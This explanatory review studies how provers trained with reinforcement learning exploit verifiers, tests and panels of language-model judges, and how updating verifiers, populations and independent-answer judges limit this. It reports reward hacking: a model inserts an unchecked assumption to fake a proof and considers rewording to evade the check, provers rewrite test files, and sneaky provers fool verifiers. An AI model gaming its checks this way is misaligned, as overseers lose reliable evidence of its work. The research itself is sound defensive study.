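| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

An incomplete proof earns credit for the share of requirements it satisfies, with more weight on the important ones. Suppose a problem has four conditions on the program's result, which together have a weight of 1, and two safety conditions, which together have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets three of the four result conditions and both safety conditions scores (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83.

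Graded rewards can be dangerous when a wrong answer can outscore a right one. Ma and colleagues avoid this by always scoring a complete proof at least one point higher than an incomplete one. They also fix the list of requirements before the prover starts, so it can't earn credit by inventing easy ones.

They tested the graded reward on a 35-billion-parameter model that had to write both the code and the proof for problems in DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the language Dafny. Before training, the model solved 66.1% of the held-out problems. It solved 93.5% after training with the graded reward, but only 71.0% after training with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. Both times, the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on the held-out problems, so both results are probably slightly too high. When the model was given the code and had to write only the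 proof, the two rewards led to similar results, 76.7% and 75.2%.

Both runs used the same verifier, so the difference came from the reward. When every attempt at a problem failed, the graded reward could still rank the attempts, while the pass/fail reward gave no training signal.

The extra checks were necessary. In one problem, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The second check caught the assumption, and on its next turn the model considered whether different wording would get past the check.

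By the end of training, the checks rarely caught any cheating. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a trick that the checks miss. The comparison of specifications is thorough because the original is known, but Ma and colleagues note that the search for unproved assumptions can catch only the commands on its forbidden list.

### Tests check only examples

Most programs have tests instead of a specification. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a prover must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9]. A function that returns the first number passes all three. If the tests never change, it will always pass, so training can reinforce it as strongly as a correct function.

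Adding tests helps, but slowly when mistakes are rare. If a program is wrong on a share e of inputs, the probability that it passes k randomly chosen tests is

(1 − e)^k

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 20 tests 82% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. Developers could also draw new tests for each attempt, so that a program that fails on some inputs earns less on average than a correct one instead of passing every time. But a mistake that affects one input in a million would still almost never lower the reward.

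A prover that can't see the tests can't read the expected outputs from them, but it can still learn from the reward which shortcuts pass. Ma and colleagues used hidden tests to train a model to fix problems in real Python projects. The share of problems whose fix passed all the tests rose from 52.7% to 82.4% on training problems and from 59.6% to 72.5% on held-out ones. The held-out problems had their own tests, so the model had probably become better at fixing software. However, those tests also covered only some of the possible inputs.

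For each problem, the model also had to write and verify a separate, simplified program that captured the required behavior. At its best, it produced complete proofs for 88.1% of the held-out problems and fixes that passed the tests for 72.5%. The proofs applied to the simplified programs, so they didn't guarantee that the real software worked.

### Tasks without a formal statement

Before using a proof checker, someone has to write a formal specification of what counts as a right answer. The specification for the greatest common divisor takes one line. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in the benchmark based on real Python projects. Nobody knows how to write one for a good summary or a promising research plan.

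Developers could ask a language model to translate each request into a formal statement, but someone would have to check the translation. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which models that wrote both the specification and the program sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak. If another language model checks the translation, the prover is again training against a judge whose mistakes the proof checker can't correct.

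## Does updating the verifier in turn with the prover solve the problem?

Updating the verifier usually makes it harder to exploit, but researchers haven't shown that updating removes the exploits. Some updated verifiers withstood every attack that researchers tried within a fixed budget. In Go, however, new attacks beat every retrained program, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train it. Updates need a trusted source of right answers, and without one they can do more harm than leaving the verifier frozen.

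### Training in rounds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted Anil and colleagues' game to language models that solve grade-school math problems. They wanted solutions that were both correct and easy to check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually much smaller than the prover. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the prover.

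They split the training problems in half, so that the two models never trained on the same problem, and then repeated these steps:

1. Collect solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. Train a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. Freeze the verifier and train a new prover against it. For each problem, the prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong ones that do.
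4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start the next round with both models back at their original weights.

Each round is therefore an experiment with a frozen verifier, and only the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next. The method approximates the verifier-first game. The equilibrium theorem doesn't cover real neural networks, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

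To compute the prover's reward, the training program takes the verifier's score for each solution and subtracts the average score of the group, which gives V′. Then

reward = c · h · V′ if V′ is positive, and −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one. Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions that score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 relative to the average. If the first is wrong and the second is right, they earn rewards of 1.5 and −0.5. The other two earn −1, whether right or wrong. In this example, a convincing solution that doesn't fit the role is penalized less than an unconvincing one that does.

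Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the prover the verifier's score if its solution fit its role and a fixed penalty if it didn't. This worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the math.

Steps 2 and 3 both need known answers. A developer who has them could reward the prover only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues found that this produced a more accurate prover. But its solutions became so hard to read that people given 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

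### Later verifiers were harder to fool

To measure progress, the researchers froze the verifier from each of five rounds and trained separate sneaky provers to attack it, using three different rewards. Attacks on later verifiers generally took more training steps. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4.

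Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

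The exploits that survived were also subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single flaw, such as a phrase translated into the wrong equation. Human checkers caught fewer of the later ones, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. For a developer who relies on human audits, each update may leave fewer exploits, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

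The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people found its solutions easier to check. But it remained less accurate than the prover trained only on right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

Kim and Lee attribute much of this loss to making one model both solve the problem and explain the solution in a checkable way. They first trained a solver with the answer key and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they convinced a small verifier, and penalized the translator for changing the answer. In its sneaky role, the translator received the true answer and tried to write a convincing solution that ended in a wrong answer.

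The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee reported only two rounds and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Separating the solver from the translator protects accuracy because the verifier's score never affects the solver, so it offers little help on tasks without an answer key to train the solver.

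### Rewarding only the verifier's score

Developers who train a prover against a judge usually don't assign the prover a role, and they reward it only with the judge's score. Kirchner and colleagues also tested this version, which most closely matches the problem of a fixed verifier. In each round, they trained the prover on the verifier's score until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then used the answer key to label right and wrong solutions from the whole run and added them to the next verifier's training data, so the answer key affected the prover only through the verifier.

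The collapse generally came later in training with each round, though it sometimes came earlier again for one size of verifier. Verifiers between about 0.3% and 1% of the prover's size benefited most. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without a collapse.

This is encouraging, but accuracy below 20% is a very late sign of trouble. A verifier would pass this test even if the prover's accuracy peaked at 60% and then fell to 25%. The updated verifiers also weren't always more robust against the sneaky provers from the main experiment, which suggests they had partly learned to recognize the mistakes of one kind of prover instead of mistakes in general.

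*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found similar results with reward models that predict human preferences. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback tended to reduce exploitation, but each round improved performance less than the one before. Restarting the prover from its original weights was reliable, though it limited how far training could go. Provers restarted from other weights often failed to recover from early exploitation. A better verifier doesn't necessarily repair a prover that has already learned an exploit, which is a reason to restart both models, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

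### Where the labels come from

Updating the verifier can fix a blind spot only if someone or something recognizes the wrong answers that the old verifier accepted. This is difficult for written mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had human experts grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded the verifier more the closer its grade came to the expert's. They then trained a prover against the verifier, used the new proofs to improve the verifier, and repeated the cycle.

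The verifier's reward also had a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct low grade while describing errors that weren't there. To close it, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check the criticisms and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating.

As the proofs became harder to grade, the labeling was automated as well. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the checking model threw out unfounded criticisms. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no criticism held up, the process labeled the proof correct. It discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

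Repeated analysis protects well against random oversights. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting an error, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, all 64 will miss it, the program will label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn from that label.

Human experts judged that the final model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. It had therefore learned much more than how to write proofs its verifier would accept. But the results include no comparison with a prover trained against a fixed verifier, so they don't show how much updating the verifier contributed.

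*RL Tango* (2025) compares updating the verifier with freezing it on a small task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The prover received one reward from the answer key for its final answer and another from the verifier for each step of its solution. When updated, the verifier learned by comparing its overall verdicts with the key. Updating both models gave the best accuracy. With a frozen verifier, the prover made no progress for 20 training steps and ended with lower accuracy than a prover trained on the answer key alone.

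Updating the verifier failed at first because most of the prover's early solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions. On five math benchmarks, a larger prover trained with an updated verifier averaged 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on the answer key alone. But the answer key was part of the reward throughout, and the researchers gradually reduced the verifier's influence to lower the risk of reward hacking. The results show that updates can make a verifier's feedback more useful, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if the verifier supplied the whole reward.

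A frozen verifier can still help when it doesn't set the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen verifier commented on the prover's drafts, and the answer key set the reward for the final version. The accuracy of the prover's first drafts rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it.

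### Demonstrations in place of labels

Examples of good work can also provide outside information. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a prover arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution program and the file that tests it. The prover could cheat by rewriting the test file. The tests remained exploitable throughout, but the researchers added a discriminator, a second model they kept updating to tell the prover's work from demonstrations. The prover's reward was 0 if the tests failed. If they passed, its reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the work was a demonstration.

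If p is how often a feature appears in the demonstrations and q is how often it appears in the prover's work, an ideal discriminator that sees only this feature gives the estimate

p / (p + q)

Another model wrote the demonstrations, and about 10% of them cheated. Suppose all the work passes the tests and the prover cheats 90% of the time. Cheating then earns a reward of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and honest work earns 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. An exploit therefore earns less reward as the prover uses it more often. But the same formula would reward cheating more than honest work if the prover cheated less often than the demonstrations, so the demonstrations have to be mostly honest.

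In the experiment, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, lower than this simple calculation predicts, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Without the discriminator, cheating stayed above 96%, even with a KL penalty. This is one of the clearest cases in which an updated model reversed an exploit during training. But the exploit was easy to recognize, and Damani and colleagues write that this kind of training is prone to instability, which they reduced but didn't eliminate.

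### One model in both roles

Using the same model as prover and verifier saves memory and keeps the verifier up to date automatically. But because both roles share parameters, training can raise the total reward by making them help each other instead of improving either one.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. Unit tests determined the reward for both tasks. The researchers warn that the model can start to write empty programs. An empty program and a serious attempt that fails the tests both earn nothing for the writing task, but the verifier might mistake the failed attempt for a correct program. The empty program is easy to recognize as wrong, so it increases the verifier's reward. To prevent this, the researchers trained the verifier only on pairs that contained at least one correct program.

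The verifier could also give every program a middling score, which is never very wrong, so the researchers rewarded it only for scores close to the truth. With both fixes, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on its first attempt than a model trained only to write programs. A version that learned to verify from programs collected before training was worse at choosing among several solutions, so keeping the verifier's examples current helped.

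The risk is greater when the model's own verdicts set the prover's reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions, such as writing three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. The model judged its own answers against a checklist, so it could raise its reward either by following the instructions better or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, it became worse at following instructions, which is consistent with a drift toward approving everything.

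Exact rules provided the gold check in the tests:

| Source of the training reward | Training steps | Score on the gold check |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate frozen 20-billion-parameter model | 500 | 84.2% |
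| A separate frozen 120-billion-parameter model | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a small gain. They included training on verdicts with known labels, training on clear-cut examples from the current run, and a penalty for approving items in answers that failed overall.

The table isn't a clean test of updating against freezing, because the runs differ in length and the separate verifiers were also stronger models. Still, the frozen copy caused almost no loss, while the same model updated on its own verdicts lost about 19 points. For this model, updating without outside information was apparently worse than not updating. Dash and colleagues also got much better results from a good frozen verifier than from a weak one that they updated carefully.

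### Cycling and forgetting

Alternating updates can also cycle. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players take turns switching to the move that beats the other's latest one. Play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and neither player becomes harder to beat.

A judge could get caught in the same kind of cycle. Suppose it learns to reject empty boasts, so the prover starts padding its answers instead. If the judge's next update uses only padded answers, it may learn to reject padding but forget to reject boasts. The prover can then go back to boasting. Gleave and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting in a simulated runner, which could no longer beat an ordinary blocker after being retrained against an adversary. Kirchner and colleagues guard against this by keeping solutions from every earlier round in the verifier's training data.

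In an experiment on writing stories, Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the prover's stories swung widely up and down during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

Progress can also be uneven for other reasons. With Kirchner and colleagues' role-first reward, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and rose again only from the fifth. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the updates were making the verifier weaker.

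### Nine rounds of Go

In Go, a program avoided most forgetting but remained exploitable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defenses against the ring attack on KataGo. The test was hard because the attackers could query the defended program's network while planning their moves and could train for as long as the researchers were willing to fund them.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defense. From December 2022, KataGo started a small share of its games against itself, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the ring attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But an adversary that the researchers trained further against the December 2023 version won 65% of games with a new kind of ring. Another adversary used a "gift attack", which tricked KataGo into giving up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier board positions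 prevented it from recapturing. After the developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, another ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games.

The second defense was closer to Kirchner and colleagues' method. For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. For the third defense, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness.

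| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
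| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Because its training data still included games from every round, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least a little search. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why the nine rounds failed. The new adversaries won with variations on the ring, such as a different size or a different group of stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences, but what KataGo learned about one variation didn't carry over reliably to the next. A judge could have the same problem if each update taught it to reject one version of an exploit and the prover then found a slightly different one.

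The weakness may well have remained despite these defenses, since Ke Jie gave his advice on beating top programs in August 2026. But a champion's remark is much weaker evidence than a new set of measured games would be.

### The price of an exploit

The nine rounds made successful attacks harder to train only when KataGo also searched more. At 256 visits per move, the separately trained adversary won over 60% of games after 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less time than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games after about 1,400 days, whereas the original had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at that level. More rounds might help further, but they would take a lot of computation, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenses.

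Making exploits harder to find may be enough for a judge, because it only has to hold up until the prover's training ends, whereas a Go program has to withstand anyone who attacks it. A developer who plans to train for 2,000 steps could test the updated judge by training a separate prover against it for 8,000 steps and checking that prover's answers with trusted labels. This test gives a safety margin only for similar provers, though. A more capable prover, or one that samples more answers per problem, might find an exploit in 2,000 steps that the test prover missed in 8,000.

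## Do populations of opponents or panels of judges help?

Populations of opponents help when their members have different weaknesses, because a trick that beats one member then fails against another. Panels of language-model judges have helped less, because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

### Learning from all past opponents

Two players who respond only to each other's latest move can go around in circles. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past moves instead. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock and follow this rule, switching to the newer move when two moves are tied:

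| Opponent's past moves | Gain from rock | Gain from paper | Gain from scissors | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 2 paper | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Scissors |

Scissors also does best in the next two rounds. After six rounds, each player has chosen rock once, paper twice and scissors three times. A mixture in those proportions has an exploitability of 1/6, compared with 1 for any single move. The moves still cycle, but their average becomes harder to exploit and, in two-player zero-sum games, converges to a Nash equilibrium.

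Lanctot and colleagues generalized this idea in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build up a population of strategies for each player:

1. Play the existing strategies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the small game that the table describes, which gives a mixture of strategies for each player.
3. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture with reinforcement learning.
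4. Add the new strategy to the population and repeat.

If the population contains only rock at first, and step 2 finds a Nash equilibrium, the method goes through three rounds:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

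In the second round, the mixture gives rock no weight because paper beats rock and ties with itself. Exploitability stays at its maximum until the population includes all three strategies, so a population can grow without becoming harder to exploit. Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case because its equilibrium uses every strategy, while the equilibria of many larger games use only a small share of the available strategies.

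Several older methods are special cases of step 2 with different mixtures. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives alternating best responses, and spreading it equally over past opponents gives fictitious play. The version in the table is called double oracle. In a finite two-player game, it must reach an equilibrium if the best responses are exact, because each round either adds a new strategy or shows that neither player can gain by switching.

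Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so this guarantee no longer holds. If training in the second round failed to discover scissors, the population would look finished even though "always paper" was still as exploitable as a strategy can be. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues' method reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but leveled off at a higher value. It won more from fixed opponents, and it also made agents less dependent on their training partners. On the larger laser-tag map, the loss from swapping partners fell from 71.7% to 15.0%.

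### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied these ideas to a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Their program, AlphaStar, trained in a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones meant to become strong. They play against each other, against frozen copies of all past players, and against players they have started losing to again.
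- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and their earlier versions, to find weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

When an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against its targets, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy of it as a new opponent. Main exploiters then restart from their original weights, league exploiters do so a quarter of the time, and main agents never do. Restarting encourages the exploiters to find something different.

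Playing all past opponents equally often would waste games on those that an agent always beats. The league therefore usually chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − agent's win rate against that opponent)^p

With p = 1, an agent that beats three opponents 50%, 90% and 100% of the time plays the first in 83% of games, the second in 17%, and the third never. A rare but effective exploit therefore gets much more weight than it would in a plain average.

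The researchers measured the value of the exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three factions:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of players. By the paper's rating formula, the gain of 284 Elo points means the full league's main agents would win about two thirds of their games against the first league's main agents.

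A second comparison used only main agents. Those that played only current versions of each other reached a rating of 1,519, but their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%. With fictitious play, in which agents train against past versions, that win rate was 69%, but the rating was only 1,143. Mixing games against current agents with games against difficult past ones gave a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%. Training against past versions therefore prevented forgetting but didn't produce strong play by itself.

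The full league had 12 learning agents, nine of them exploiters, and created almost 900 players in 44 days. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when people can play it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, so the original league probably missed some.

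Much of the league's variety came from human games. All the agents started by imitating them, and the main agents earned extra reward for following strategies sampled from them. Without any human data, the rating in the smaller experiment was 149.

### Frozen partners with different habits

A population can be useful even if its members are no longer learning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately, each playing a version of *Overcooked* with a copy of itself. They saved each agent at the start, middle and end of training, froze all 96 versions, and trained a new agent to cooperate with them. Partners from separate runs had different habits, and the earlier versions were less skilled.

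When the new agent was paired with a model of human play, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the 32 finished partners. Adding partners with different network designs didn't improve the new agent's score, but it did help when training left out the partners' early versions.

In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with all 96 versions scored higher than agents trained by self-play, agents trained with a frozen imitation of human players, and an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together. Strouse and colleagues explain that agents that learn together in a cooperative game tend to come to play the same way, so a large population of them may offer little more variety than a single partner.

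Even a population of separately trained partners can leave out strategies that people use. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every partner in the population learns to make it. An agent trained with them then spoils the plans of a person who wants to make tomato soup.

### Populations with language models

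Language models can now generate new strategies and serve as opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes new strategies as readable programs, replacing a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write better answers than three other models, and chooses among these opponents by Elo rating.

One frozen 14-billion-parameter judge decides every comparison in *Elo-Evolve*. If that judge prefers confident wording, confident wording will help against all three opponents. The variety of opponents protects the model from learning to beat only one of them, but protecting against the judge's quirks requires a variety of judges.

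### More convincing, not more correct

Zhou tested whether judges from different model families provide that variety. The prover, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. For each problem, training paired accepted answers with rejected ones and made the accepted ones more likely. Zhou used a hidden answer key to measure accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

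Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, it could have become a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original model to judge answers to a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the prover's wrong answers before training and 89% afterward, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. On average, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than before. They were neatly laid out but arithmetically wrong, and they hadn't filled up with odd phrases. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

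The accuracy was low by design. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to leave it plenty of wrong answers to improve on. This matters because only wrong answers can push acceptance above accuracy, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. The results after training came close to this limit only where accuracy was low:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
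|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The table uses the prover's starting accuracy to calculate the largest possible gap, which works only if training doesn't make the prover less accurate. Wang's weakest judge ended up accepting everything from a prover whose accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%. The resulting gap was 98 points, above the maximum of 67 calculated from the starting accuracy.

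Accuracy can also be low when reasoning isn't suppressed. When a small Qwen3 model wrote programs with its normal reasoning, 30% passed the hidden tests, and the model's own verdicts overstated the pass rate by 27.5 points even before any training. Choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16 raised this gap to 59 points and hardly changed the share that passed.

Exploitation didn't always occur, even at low accuracy. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in both roles, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

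### Three families, one blind spot

Zhou then gave the Qwen prover's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run most favorable to the panel. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Even in the best run, requiring three judges to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone. Requiring unanimity also meant that the panel accepted only 64% of right answers.

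If the three judges had made independent errors, multiplying their false-positive rates would give the panel's rate. That product is 24% before training, far below the actual 44%, so the judges already shared many mistakes. Training against one judge made all three easier to fool. Afterward, even a panel with independent errors would have accepted 47% of wrong answers, much closer to the actual 55%.

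Using the unanimous panel as the training reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The larger Qwen judge, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Zhou explains this with a shared signal. Suppose each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and accepts more plausible answers more often. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) the judges' probabilities of accepting it. If the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, the unanimous panel's false-positive rate is

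average of q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) · (average of q₂) · (average of q₃)

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, three judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but here they all accept 36.5% (half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³). If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, the rate rises to 72.9%.

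A majority vote or a weighted vote has the same problem. More plausible answers are at least as likely to pass as less plausible ones, as long as an extra vote in favor can never turn acceptance into rejection. But this is true only of judges that respond to plausibility. A calculator that recomputes a sum would reject a wrong total however plausible it is.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Other studies have measured how much judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

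k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As k grows, the value approaches 1/0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons are a little unfair to the panel, because a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and people often disagree about these sentences. Kohli didn't train a prover against the panel, and doing so could make the judges' shared errors matter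 more.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that panels help a little. They had a very weak model write 32 answers to each math problem and used judges to pick one. Using the average score of five judges led to a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. A perfect judge would have picked a right answer for 37%. The panel also overestimated its chosen answers much less than single judges did. More elaborate ways of combining the scores gave no detectable improvement over the plain average.

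They also prove that developers can't detect shared errors from the judges' scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five judges overrated it by the same amount. Disagreement among judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so agreement isn't evidence of safety. Yue and Vance found a similar problem with wrongly rejected answers. A majority vote of five judges still taught models to refuse questions about the capitals of former states.

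### Judges that answer first

Changing how a single judge worked helped far more than adding judges. Zhou first told the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the prover's answer if it was uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept only if the two answers matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could still see the prover's solution. A Llama judge that answered first accepted 3.5%.

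A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge could solve about 93% of them, which gives a limit of about 7%. Its false-positive rate under the first instruction was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the prover's answers must have been influencing the judge's.

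Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the prover's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the prover's accuracy didn't improve.

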